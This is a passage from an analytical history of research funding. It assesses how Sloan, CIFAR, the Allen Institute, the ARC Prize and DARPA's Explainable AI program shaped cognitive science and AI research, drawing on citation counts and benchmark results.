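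Sloan accepted the report and made grants on condition that universities used them to promote communication between disciplines. Howard Gardner's history of the field, *The Mind's New Science* (1985), puts the commitment at up to $15 million, later raised to $20 million. Much of this paid for research centers. The University of Massachusetts received two grants, one from 1978 to 1980 for linguists and computer scientists and another from 1980 to 1985. According to *From grammar to meaning*, a volume honoring the linguist Gennaro Chierchia, one of the best results of the first grant was a new post in psycholinguistics, which Sloan funded for its first two years. Lyn Frazier, who got the post, soon began joint research with two members of the psychology department.

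#### What the grants changed

Some of the response was researchers relabeling themselves. Gardner repeats a joke of the time that people woke up one morning to find they had been cognitive scientists all their lives. But the field had also begun to form on its own. The University of Chicago and Hampshire College had organized programs by about 1970. The journal *Cognitive Science* began in 1977, before any Sloan grant that Miller describes, and the journal's founders set up the Cognitive Science Society in 1979.

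Sloan's grants probably did more for institutions than for ideas. In *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science*, Stillings (1993) reports on a National Science Foundation workshop that found more than 40 undergraduate programs in the United States. He says that Sloan's large grants "facilitated" the growth of the field, and mentions three conferences on teaching that Sloan also funded. These changes outlasted the money, since a university does not easily undo faculty hires and new courses. But most of the programs had no department and relied heavily on other departments' existing courses. The workshop's participants also thought there were too few students to supply the field with researchers.

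Sloan did not follow up the program. Miller says that seminars and symposia between the disciplines flourished for several years, and that many scholars came to know and tolerate one another's work. One of the smaller grants may have had the largest effect. Michael Gazzaniga at Cornell's medical school used it to start what became cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain carries out mental tasks. Pennisi reports in *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience* that the McDonnell and Pew foundations later put up $12 million for the field, including grants of $1.2 million to each of six institutions, for which more than a dozen universities competed.

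#### Núñez and colleagues' test

In 2019 *What happened to cognitive science?*, by Rafael Núñez and colleagues, examined whether the disciplines had ever become one field. Two of its measures came from publications: the departments of authors in the journal *Cognitive Science*, and which journals cited it and which it cited. The other two came from universities: the subjects in which the faculty of cognitive science departments had trained, and the courses that degree programs required. Psychology had largely absorbed the research, and degree programs differed in what they required students to learn. Núñez and colleagues concluded from all four measures that the field had failed to become coherent.

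Earlier counts support them on the first measure. Schunn, Crowley and Okada checked the departments of first authors in *Cognitive Science*. In the journal's first five years, 41 percent were computer scientists, and by 2002, 64 percent were psychologists. Linguists, philosophers and neuroscientists each averaged under 5 percent over the whole period. Schunn and colleagues think the computer scientists left because AI got its own association in the early 1980s, with a new journal and conference. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, cites a later count of submissions, in which the share from AI and computer science fell from 25.3 percent in the early 2000s to 11.6 percent in the late 2010s. This was a serious loss for a program meant to bring disciplines together, because AI had been one of the three central ones in the 1970s.

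The same sources contain some evidence on the other side. Schunn and colleagues asked researchers with papers at the society's annual meetings about their training. Among papers with more than one author, 47 percent in 1994 and 57 percent in 1995 had authors from different disciplines. Almost all of these teams included a cognitive psychologist or a computer scientist. Such collaboration was common but no more productive than the ordinary kind, since 61 percent of the mixed teams later published the work elsewhere, compared with 63 percent of the others. There are no figures for such researchers before the Sloan grants, so how much the program contributed is unknown.

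*Topics in Cognitive Science* published eleven commentaries on the study. Gentner agreed that psychology had become too dominant but denied that anyone had planned a single theory. She asked two founders of the society, Donald Norman and Allan Collins. Norman replied that he "most definitely did NOT believe" there would ever be one coherent view of cognition, and Collins said he hadn't thought about the question. They had wanted a journal in which neighboring fields could discuss related problems. The Sloan report does describe "a common research objective", to discover what the mind can represent and compute and how the brain does it. But people can share an objective without sharing a theory, so Gentner seems to be right about the founders. Miller, however, admitted in 2003 that he still found the dream of a unified science irresistible.

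Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, objected to the method Núñez and colleagues used to analyze citations. Hierarchical clustering sorts journals into a tree by repeatedly joining the most similar ones, so each journal can sit on only one branch. A journal that draws on psychology, linguistics and computer science is grouped with the field it cites most, which will be psychology, since most of its authors are psychologists. Even so, Schunn pointed out, the trees for 2000, 2007 and 2014 show the core cognitive science journals growing closer to one another and further from traditional cognitive psychology. He also thought it unfair to judge a young field by a standard taken from physics, when psychologists still disagree about the main cause of forgetting.

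Others defended the field more broadly. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.’s (2019) ‘What happened to cognitive science?'*, said that the study had used the wrong criteria and that research and teaching were thriving. Goldstone (2019), in *Becoming cognitive science*, argued that the field does have a coherent subject, which is what minds are, where they come from and how they work. *Missing the Forest for the Trees* took the middle position that cognitive science was alive and well but had not followed its founders' path. In their reply, *For the Sciences They Are A‐Changin’* (2020), Núñez and colleagues held to their conclusion, saying that several disciplines had worked side by side without merging into one.

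A program can steer a field without causing a merger. Sloan appears to have changed where some researchers worked and whom they talked to, and some of those changes lasted. It is less likely to have changed what most of them studied. To find out, someone would have to compare universities that received the grants with similar ones that did not, and none of the commentators did this.

### CIFAR and the neural-network researchers

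The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, now known as CIFAR, is a charity that gets much of its money from Canadian governments as well as from private donors. It has few laboratories or staff scientists. It chooses a question, appoints researchers who keep their university jobs, and pays for them to meet and exchange students. In 2004 it started a program called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception to study how the brain makes sense of what it sees and hears, and how a computer might learn to do the same. The usual accounts put the program's budget at a few hundred thousand dollars a year.

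Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto proposed and ran the program. He had moved to Canada in 1987, partly because he disliked how much American AI research depended on military money, and a CIFAR fellowship had helped bring him there. The members included Yann LeCun of New York University and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. All three were already working on neural networks, so CIFAR did not bring them to the topic.

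By 2004 most other researchers had stopped working on neural networks. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Training means changing the weights until the output is right. The standard method, back-propagation, starts from the error in the output and works backward to calculate how much each weight contributed. Alspector and Dietterich explain that before about 2010 researchers mostly trained networks with only two layers of weights, and that rival methods such as support vector machines did as well or better. These methods also had mathematical guarantees. With two layers, a person still had to decide which features of an image the network should look at. A deeper network could in principle learn the features itself, but training one took far more computation than was available then.

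In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way around this. They trained a deep network one layer at a time, without labeled examples, so that each layer learned to model the output of the one below. Instead of back-propagation, they used a rule that adjusted each weight almost entirely from the activity of the two units it connected. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote in *Deep learning* (2015), a review in *Nature*, that a group brought together by CIFAR had revived interest in deep networks around 2006. They are not impartial, since they were the group's main members. But Hinton, who led the group, did publish the layer-by-layer method two years into the program, and other laboratories adopted it.

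#### DARPA's Deep Learning program

In 2009 DARPA started a program named Deep Learning. DARPA had supported neural networks for eight years from 1988 and then lost interest. Alspector and Dietterich, who do not give the program's budget, say the best example of a deep learning system at the time was Hinton's 2006 network. DARPA was therefore backing a line of work that already existed, and some of its money went to people in CIFAR's circle, including LeCun's group in New York. Andrew Ng's group at Stanford, which was already training networks on graphics chips, was also a contractor.

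Both funders expected the progress to come mainly from learning without labels. That was reasonable because labeled examples were scarce and expensive, and children learn to see without anyone naming every object for them.

#### The 2012 contest

ImageNet is a collection of millions of photographs that paid online workers sorted into categories. Fei-Fei Li began it at Princeton in 2007. From 2010 her group held an annual contest in which programs had to recognize 1,000 kinds of object after training on 1.2 million labeled images. A program could make five guesses for each test picture, and it failed if none was right. The best entries failed on 28.2 percent of the pictures in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two of Hinton's students, entered a deep network that failed on 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

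*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, described a network with eight layers and about 60 million weights. Training took five to six days on two graphics chips sold for video games. Most of the network's components were old. Back-propagation dated from 1986, and LeCun had developed the convolutional design, in which a small detector slides over the whole image, at Bell Laboratories by the 1990s. Two components were newer. A simpler type of unit made the network learn several times faster, and dropout, which switches off half the units at random during each training step, kept it from memorizing the pictures.

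Hinton's and LeCun's groups had done much of the work on the newer components, so CIFAR can claim some credit for them. It can claim less for training without labels, the method with which its group had revived the field. The 2012 network did not use that method, though the paper says its authors expected it to help, and later systems mostly did without it too. Alspector and Dietterich write that since 2009 deep learning has mainly used back-propagation on labeled examples, and that Hinton's earlier approach became the exception. The two funders had backed the right kind of model, but not the training method that most later systems used.

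Koch and Peterson go further and say that deep learning took over because it benefited uniquely from large datasets and faster computers, without any major intellectual advance. The 2012 paper partly supports them, reporting that all its experiments suggested the results would improve with faster chips and bigger datasets. In a short essay included in Alspector and Dietterich's article, the chip designer Dan Hammerstrom says processors had become thousands of times faster since the early 1990s. Video-game players had paid for much of the development of graphics chips, and neither CIFAR nor DARPA had a part in that.

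The best evidence about what would have happened anyway comes from Switzerland. In 2010 and 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano trained deep networks on graphics chips with ordinary back-propagation. They set a record on handwritten digits and won a traffic-sign recognition contest. The group belonged to neither program. Its members or someone else would probably have applied the method to ImageNet before long, since the data and the chips were available to everyone. CIFAR may have brought the result forward by one or a few years, and without it the winners would very likely have been different people.

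CIFAR looks better on the first three tests than this suggests. It moved few established researchers to neural networks, but it gave some who already worked on them a reason to stay when journals and conferences had little interest in their work. Keeping people who would otherwise leave is also a form of steering. Hinton and Bengio had university posts and other Canadian grants, so they might have stayed regardless. Their students are stronger evidence of CIFAR's influence, because a student who chooses an unpopular topic needs to believe that a community exists. After 2012, companies took over. Google bought the small firm that Hinton and his two students had formed, and Facebook hired LeCun to run a laboratory. The change has lasted, though industry's money has sustained it.

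DARPA's program is harder to credit with the 2012 result. It began after the group had formed and the 2006 method was known, and the winning team worked in Hinton's laboratory in Toronto, without the American military funding he had avoided. The program did support other groups that could respond quickly to the result, and it trained some of the people companies then hired.

### The Allen Institute for AI and the school exams

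Paul Allen wanted a computer that could read a textbook and answer questions about it. From the early 2000s he paid for Project Halo, in which specialists translated parts of a chemistry textbook into formal logic. The resulting programs answered some questions from college-level exams, but by the project's estimate, entering the knowledge cost about $10,000 a page. The difficulty of entering knowledge by hand had also stopped the builders of expert systems in the 1980s.

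In 2014 Allen opened the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, headed by Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist from the University of Washington. Its staff were salaried employees, so they did not have to find grants. In 2018 Allen committed a further $125 million over three years, partly for research on giving machines common sense, and he died later that year.

One of the first projects, Aristo, continued Halo's aim with a different method and a test that anyone could understand. Peter Clark, who had worked on Halo, led a team that tried to build a program that could pass New York State's science exams for schoolchildren. The team left out questions that had diagrams or needed a written answer, so the program only had to choose among printed options, usually four, and random guessing would score about 25 percent.

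The team thought the exams would require knowledge and reasoning. A fourth-grade question may ask which object would best conduct electricity, and a program that only matches words can go wrong if no text mentions that object. Aristo used several programs, which the team called solvers. One searched a large body of text for a sentence containing the question and an answer. Another measured how often words in the question and the answer occur near each other. Others reasoned over tables of facts or chains of simple statements. A final program learned how much weight to give each solver and combined their answers.

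| Year | Exam | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Grade 4 | Logical rules with probabilities | 47.5% |
| 2016 | Grade 4 | Aristo, with several solvers | 71.3% |
| 2016 | Grade 8 | Winner of the institute's public contest | 59.3% |
| 2019 | Grade 8 | Aristo, with pretrained language models | 91.6% |
| 2019 | Grade 12 | The same system | 83.5% |

The exams differ, so only the first two rows are directly comparable. In the public contest, which ended in 2016, several hundred teams competed for $80,000 in prizes on eighth-grade questions. The top three finished within about a point of one another. All three relied mainly on searching text, and the institute concluded that search alone would not go much further. In 2018 it published the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC, unrelated to the ARC Prize), a set of harder questions chosen because simple search and word-matching programs had got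 them wrong.

#### Where the last gains came from

The jump to 91.6 percent came with pretrained language models. Researchers first train such a model to predict missing words in an enormous amount of text, then adapt it to a particular task with far fewer examples. Google released one called BERT in late 2018, and Facebook released an improved version, RoBERTa, in July 2019. Clark's team adapted both models to answering questions, first on a collection of English reading exams from Chinese schools and then on science questions. With each question, the model also received some sentences that Aristo's search program had found.

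*From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark et al., 2019) reports each solver's score on an eighth-grade test of 119 questions. The best of the older solvers, which counted how often words occur together, got about 82 right. The solver built on Facebook's RoBERTa model got 105, and the complete system, which combined all the solvers, got 109. So about 23 of the 27 questions gained over the best older solver came with RoBERTa, and four came from combining it with the other solvers. The institute contributed to the gain of 23 by collecting the practice questions and building the search program, but its five years of work on reasoning over tables and facts added little to the final score.

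This looks like a clear case of default progress, although the institute also helped to develop the method that overtook its own exam project. In early 2018, another team at the institute, working with the University of Washington, published ELMo, one of the first pretrained language models to improve results on many tasks at once. BERT's developers both built on ELMo and competed with it. The exam project had not aimed to produce such models, and pretraining would have spread without ELMo because Google and OpenAI were already working on similar models.

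Results on the harder questions followed the same pattern. Aristo answered 64 percent of them correctly in 2019. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4, a general model not built for school science, got 96.3 percent. By then, developers of language models had been reporting scores on the set for years, so the institute influenced how companies measured their models much more than how they built them.

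Aristo's researchers turned to systems that could explain their answers step by step. The institute as a whole now concentrates on language models that outsiders can study. It has released its OLMo models, the first in 2024, along with their training data and code, which the large companies keep to themselves. It also develops AI tools for scientists and for environmental monitoring. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia together promised it $152 million to build open models for science. The institute Allen funded has outlived him and keeps a good number of researchers outside the companies, but few of them still work on the problem he started Halo to solve.

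### The ARC Prize

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, argued that the field should measure how efficiently a system learns something new, rather than its skill at particular tasks. He thought skill at a task shows little about intelligence if a system can acquire it through unlimited training or data. To measure learning efficiency, he made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles later called ARC-AGI-1.

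Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, with the same rule turning the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. In an easy puzzle, the first grid might contain several shapes and the second only the largest. Every puzzle has a different rule, and Chollet kept some puzzles secret so that memorizing the published ones would not help. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, wrote 142 simple grid operations by hand and had a program search for combinations that fitted the examples. The program solved about 20 percent of the secret puzzles.

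Language models did badly on ARC. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in mid-2024, solved about 5 percent of the tasks. That June, Chollet and Mike Knoop, a cofounder of the software company Zapier, announced the ARC Prize, which offered more than $1 million, with the largest part going to the first entry to solve 85 percent. Chollet said in an interview that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room" and that OpenAI had set back progress toward general intelligence by five to ten years. The prize was meant to draw researchers to other ideas and get them to publish. Entrants had to release their code to win, and their programs had to finish within 12 hours on modest hardware without internet access, which kept out the large companies' models.

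#### What entrants built

More than 1,400 teams entered in 2024. The best score rose from 33 to 55.5 percent during the contest. The team that reached 55.5 percent did not release its code, so first prize went to a team that scored 53.5 percent.

Most of the strongest entries used language models. A model normally stops learning when its training ends, but the winners trained a small one further on each puzzle. Their program took the puzzle's few examples, made many more by rotating the grids and swapping the colors, briefly trained the model on them, and then had it produce an answer. It also checked whether the model still rated that answer best when the puzzle was rotated or recolored. According to the organizers' report on the 2024 contest, no entry that had a language model answer directly, without this extra training, scored above 11 percent. Other entrants had a model write thousands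 of short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples.

The extra training was the kind of idea that Chollet had hoped for. One competitor, Jack Cole, had already used it in an earlier ARC contest in 2023, but the prize's money and publicity spread it from one team to many, and academic groups began to study it. Researchers submitted 47 papers for the prize's paper awards in 2024 and 90 in 2025. In one of the winning papers of 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, described a network of 7 million weights that improved its answer over repeated passes. It did better on the puzzles than many language models thousands of times its size.

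#### Who closed the gap

In December 2024, a few weeks after the contest, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7 percent of a similar set of secret puzzles, and 87.5 percent when it used 172 times as much computing power. The organizers had offered their largest prize for 85 percent, but o3 was ineligible because it ran on OpenAI's machines and its code was private. OpenAI had trained it to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, mainly for mathematics, science and programming. OpenAI had also trained it on three-quarters of the published practice puzzles.

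Chollet had a point in saying that larger models alone would not solve the puzzles. o3 worked because it reasoned at length about each one, and he called it a surprising and important advance. But o3 came from OpenAI, the laboratory he had accused of holding the field back. OpenAI had shown o1, an earlier model of the same type, in September, so it must have started developing such models well before the prize.

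The organizers responded with new puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same form, but solving its puzzles requires applying several rules at once or a rule that depends on context. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions. A player has to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with a person.

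| Date | Puzzles | System | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Contest winner | Contest entry | About 20% |
| November 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Prize winner | Contest entry | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3 | General model | 75.7%; 87.5% with more computing |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI's o3 | General model | 3% |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Prize winner | Contest entry | 24% |
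| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | General model | 95.8% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best general models at launch | General model | Under 1% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | General model | 79% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | General model | 70.3%; 100% with an adapted setup |

The figures for May 2025 and March 2026 come from the organizers' papers on the two sets of puzzles. The November 2026 figures appear in two articles by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The organizers verified Astra's score of 100 percent.

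Contest entries and general models did not compete on equal terms, so the table can't show whose ideas were better. The 2025 winner, a team from Nvidia, solved 24 percent of ARC-AGI-2 for about 20 cents a puzzle with a small model it had trained on many artificial puzzles. For a few months in 2025, entries like this were ahead of the companies' general models, which overtook them before the end of that year and solved nearly all of the puzzles the following year.

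Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ because of the software that connects the model to the game, which determines how the model sees the screen, what it can note down and how it sends its moves. On the standard setup, which is meant to treat all models alike, Astra solved less than Claude Fable 5.2. With software adapted to OpenAI's models, it scored 100 percent. The gap that the organizers described in March 2026 therefore closed in eight months, but the setup accounts for some of the last 30 points.

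The prize may have influenced the companies too. During 2025 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all reported ARC scores when they released new models, although they had no grant and no hope of winning the prize. DARPA's speech tests had a similar effect on unfunded laboratories in Europe. The effect also had a drawback. When the organizers tested a version of Gemini 3 in late 2025, its reasoning used the color code from the ARC puzzles, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The model had evidently seen a great deal of ARC material in training. A score from such a model partly reflects practice, which Chollet had designed the test to exclude.

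The contests brought in newcomers and gave some researchers a reason to work on small systems that learn from a handful of examples. It is not yet known whether those researchers will continue once the prizes end. The general models would almost certainly have learned to reason without the prize, because their developers wanted better results in mathematics and programming, which are worth far more to them than a million dollars.

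## DARPA names the weaknesses of deep learning, 2015–2023

DARPA had already built research programs around the weaknesses of deep learning, much as Chollet built his puzzles around something language models did badly. After the 2012 ImageNet contest, companies spent heavily to make neural networks more accurate, while DARPA's managers looked for what accurate networks still lacked. The networks gave no reasons for their decisions, had no common sense, and forgot old tasks while learning new ones, and an attacker could fool them with tiny changes to an image. Between 2016 and 2019 DARPA announced a program on each of these weaknesses.

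### What the Explainable AI program asked for

The program on reasons, Explainable AI (XAI), had the widest influence, and a research area now goes by its name. Its manager, Dave Gunning, had earlier funded Daphne Koller's probabilistic models. In his August 2016 briefing for applicants, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), he described an analyst searching a huge collection of images and video for items of interest. Software recommends some items, and the analyst has to decide which are false alarms. A network of that time might only label a photograph as a cat, with a probability of 93 percent. Gunning wanted a system that would also point to the fur, whiskers and claws.

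The call covered three kinds of work. Developers would build explainable models, learning programs that could explain their outputs with little loss of accuracy. The same teams would design explanation interfaces that people without AI expertise could understand. A separate team would review psychologists' theories of explanation and turn them into a computational model that could predict which explanations would work.

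Each developer team needed both a machine-learning group and a group that studied how people use computers. This rule was probably the part of the design most likely to change what researchers did, because a machine-learning group could not win by submitting its current work alone. Gunning expected to pay each team between $800,000 and $2 million a year. DARPA chose 11 developer teams, which at those rates would have cost about $35 million to $88 million over the four years from May 2017. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition led the psychology team.

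*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes three strategies that DARPA took from "promising research at the time". The first was to change a neural network so that it learned features people recognize, or to train a second network to describe it. The second was to use a method whose structure a person can follow, such as a short list of if-then rules. The third was to treat any model as a black box and infer an explanation by experimenting with it.

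Gunning presented these strategies with a chart on which the most accurate methods were the hardest to explain. He labeled the chart "notional", and it was not based on data. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, reprinted it in 2019 and called it a fictional depiction. She argued that for many important decisions a simple model can be just as accurate, and that people should use one instead of explaining a black box. Rudin had helped develop the rule lists that Gunning and Aha give as an early example of an interpretable model. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) lists her article as the second most cited in its collection of XAI papers, so the program's starting assumption that more accurate models are harder to explain was in serious dispute within the field that took the program's name.

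### How the teams tested explanations

DARPA insisted that teams test explanations on people, because a computer cannot tell whether an explanation has helped someone. The evaluation framework had five measures:

- whether users found the explanation clear and useful;
- whether they had an accurate mental model of the system, meaning that they could predict what it would do and where it would fail;
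- whether they did their own task better;
- whether they trusted the system when they should and doubted it when they should not;
- whether they could correct its errors, which DARPA treated as extra credit.

Experiments compared people who got full explanations with people who got partial ones or none, and with people who used an ordinary system that could not produce explanations. The Naval Research Laboratory, where Aha worked, was the government's evaluator.

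Gunning had planned for something like the shared tests in speech recognition. Teams would choose their own problems for the first 18 months, and then the evaluator would give them common ones. He asked applicants to avoid problems tailored to a single project and to think of problems that could grow into an open international competition. This plan seems to have been followed only in part. By 2019 Gunning and Aha were describing the later problems as ones the developers and the evaluator had selected, and at least one team did its final study on a task it had designed. No single score emerged that could rank the teams or attract unfunded entrants, as word error rate had done in speech recognition.

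### What one team learned

The program ended in 2021, and its managers and several of its teams published accounts of it that year. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) were unusually frank about failure in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*. They worked at Charles River Analytics, a company near Boston, with partners at the University of Massachusetts and Brown University.

Druce and colleagues began with a program that had learned to play the video game Amidar by trial and error. They wanted explanations of the form "it turned west to avoid the enemy, and would have kept going if the enemy had not been there", but their software could not produce sensible ones. After much debugging, they suspected that the problem was in the game-playing program instead. They changed the game slightly, for example by removing enemies or marking part of the board as already visited, and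 the program's score collapsed. It had memorized good moves for the situations it usually met and had not learned a general rule. They compared it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and has no idea what he would have done in a different scene.

This finding is useful because it means that some systems have no explanation of the kind a user wants. It also led the team to measure how well different learning methods coped with unfamiliar versions of a game. In one game, after training on 10,000 variants, a newer method handled 90 percent of new variants, compared with 80 percent for the method the team had started with.

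In the final study, players defended a base in the strategy game StarCraft 2 and could hand half of their soldiers to an AI helper. The helper was good in some situations and bad in others, so players had a reason to learn when to rely on it. An earlier version of the task had been too complicated for anyone to understand the helper in the hour available. In the revised version, players understood the helper better and scored higher after seeing explanations, and the team found no significant improvement without them. The result is encouraging, but the team had adjusted the task until explanations had a fair chance of helping.

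Results elsewhere in the program were mixed. Oregon State University's team compared four combinations of two kinds of explanation and found that none was clearly best. The psychologists came to doubt the program's original assumption that users absorb the explanations a machine gives them. They found that people work out explanations for themselves and learn a lot from seeing a system fail.

A wider survey, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), covered user studies from the whole field and found that explanations did not help consistently across applications. DARPA had hoped for a toolkit of techniques that would work for many users and tasks. These results suggest that explanations need to be designed for each task and tested on it.

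### Methods that existed before the program

Researchers had wanted AI systems to explain themselves since at least the 1970s. MYCIN, a medical expert system built at Stanford, could answer "why" by stating the rule it was using. William Clancey, who worked on it as a student, found that this did not teach doctors the reasons behind the rules. He later joined the XAI program's psychology team, and his page *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists a 2021 article on lessons from tutoring programs of that era among the team's products. The team's literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), has a long section on this history. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) explains that people could trace the steps of earlier systems, and that later methods worked better but were harder to explain.

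The methods that people now associate with XAI also came first, as their dates show.

| Method | First appeared | How it explains a decision | Connection to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 2013 | Marks the pixels where a small change would most affect the score | None at the time |
| LIME | February 2016 | Fits a simple model to the black box's behavior near one input | Cited as earlier research |
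| Grad-CAM | October 2016 | Highlights the regions of an image that most supported the answer | Two of its developers joined a team |
| Network dissection | April 2017 | Matches units inside a network to concepts such as "lamp" | One of its developers joined a team |
| SHAP | May 2017 | Divides credit among the inputs by a rule from game theory | Its developers were not on a team |

LIME, from the University of Washington, is an example of the black-box strategy. To explain why a network has called a picture a wolf, LIME makes many copies of the picture with different patches hidden and records the network's answer for each. It then fits a weighted sum to those answers, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. Patches with large weights mattered most to the network's answer. In their 2016 paper, LIME's inventors deliberately trained a classifier that recognized wolves by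 the snow behind them. Of 27 graduate students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it at first, and only 3 did after seeing the explanations. So researchers were also testing explanations on people, the central idea of DARPA's evaluation, before the program began.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) nevertheless credits the program with funding both LIME and Grad-CAM. The original work on both methods came too early for the program to have funded it. LIME's inventors thanked a research center that DARPA helped sponsor, but under a different program. Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra had published Grad-CAM seven months before the contracts began, and they continued the work under the program. Gunning's (2017) progress report, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, lists both of them on the team led by Raytheon BBN, with Grad-CAM as one of the team's techniques. The money may have improved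 and spread such methods, but the researchers were already working on them.

The most-cited papers also suggest that the program did not produce a widely used new method. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected 5,199 papers and listed the ten computer science papers that XAI researchers in that discipline cited most. Eight had appeared before May 2017, SHAP appeared that month, and the tenth, a review of what social scientists know about explanation, appeared in June. All ten are too early to be products of the program's grants. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, which exaggerates the pattern, but Jacovi's collection runs to the end of 2022, more than a year after the program finished. A widely used method from the program would probably have shown up by then.

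### Counting the papers

Every count shows very few papers before 2016 and many after 2018. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of papers from leading AI conferences and journals, included 5 from 2014 and 3 from 2015. The number rose steadily from 2016 and jumped in 2018. Shrinivasa and colleagues report an earlier count of 13,961 records in the Web of Science, a database of journals and conferences. They kept 1,521 papers after cleaning their data. Few of these dated from before 2018, and the number rose steeply after 2020 and peaked in 2023 and 2024, so research on the subject has clearly outlasted the program.

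The counts are much weaker evidence that research on the subject was rare before 2016, because they depend on the words researchers used. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* suggests that its early figures may be low because terms such as "interpretability" and "explainable AI" were not yet in use. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, compared search terms in the Scopus database. They found interest in interpretable models throughout the period from 2012, while interest in techniques for explaining models spread only from 2017. Some of the apparent growth therefore reflects a change in vocabulary.

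Jacovi's collection began with a search for papers with at least two of the field's keywords, which found 3,101. Lists that other people had compiled and the citations in those papers then added 1,414 that the search had missed. Jacovi notes that the field's terms are much newer than the field itself, so a keyword search will probably miss more of the older papers than the newer ones and make the field's growth look steeper than it was.

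Whole research communities also adopted the new term. *A bibliometric analysis of the explainable artificial intelligence research field* found that about a third of contributions to XAI came from researchers in fuzzy logic. Fuzzy logic dates from the 1960s and lets a statement be partly true, so that a room can be "warm" to degree 0.7. Programs that use it can reason with rules stated in ordinary words, and its supporters had long presented it as easy to understand. Some of them probably started new work on explanation after 2016, but they could hardly have supplied a third of a new field unless much of their existing research was also counted as XAI. The term *nanotechnology* had come to cover existing work in materials science and chemistry in the same way.

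#### DARPA, European law and general growth

Researchers disagree about what caused the rise of explainable AI. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* says that DARPA's program made XAI a formal research field. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes much of the exponential growth in methods to regulations such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Encyclopedia.pub, an online reference site, lists DARPA's program, the Chinese government's 2017 plan for AI and the GDPR together.

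Either DARPA's program or the GDPR could explain the 2018 jump, and their timing makes their effects hard to separate. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, four months before Gunning's briefing, and it took effect in May 2018, a year after DARPA's contracts began. It limits decisions made entirely by computer and entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, and the dispute drew researchers in. An article on that right, in circulation by the summer of 2016, is among the papers that mathematicians in Jacovi's collection cite most.

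Jacovi found that XAI research outside computer science grew fastest in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The 2016 growth came before DARPA had signed any contract, which is some evidence against crediting the program. But AI research as a whole grew far more slowly than XAI, from about 200,000 publications in 2010 to almost 500,000 in 2021 according to Stanford University's AI Index, so general growth is probably not the whole explanation. These patterns don't provide an estimate of the program's effect, and no study appears to have isolated it. A researcher could compare everything the 11 winning teams published before and after 2017 with the work of applicants who narrowly missed, but that would leave out the program's influence on people who never applied. Eleven teams can have written only a small part of the literature, so most of any effect must have come through the name and the publicity.

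The program did influence how researchers talk about testing explanations. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) calls DARPA's guidelines on measurement a "focal point" for the field, but far fewer researchers ran the tests. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) covers 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability. Only 253 used terms that suggested people had taken part in an evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7 percent of all the papers, reported a study with people. The true share is probably higher, since a paper can describe such a study in other words, and some methods are only for the engineers who build the models. Even at ten times that share, the great majority of papers would fall short of what DARPA had required.

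DARPA's term "XAI" therefore spread much further than the program's working methods. Any researcher could adopt the term, but a study with users takes months and a team with the right skills, and researchers outside the program had no DARPA money to pay for one. The term is also loose, and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* complains that it now covers researchers with incompatible goals. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computation inside a network, developed largely with other funders and for other purposes.

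### AI Next

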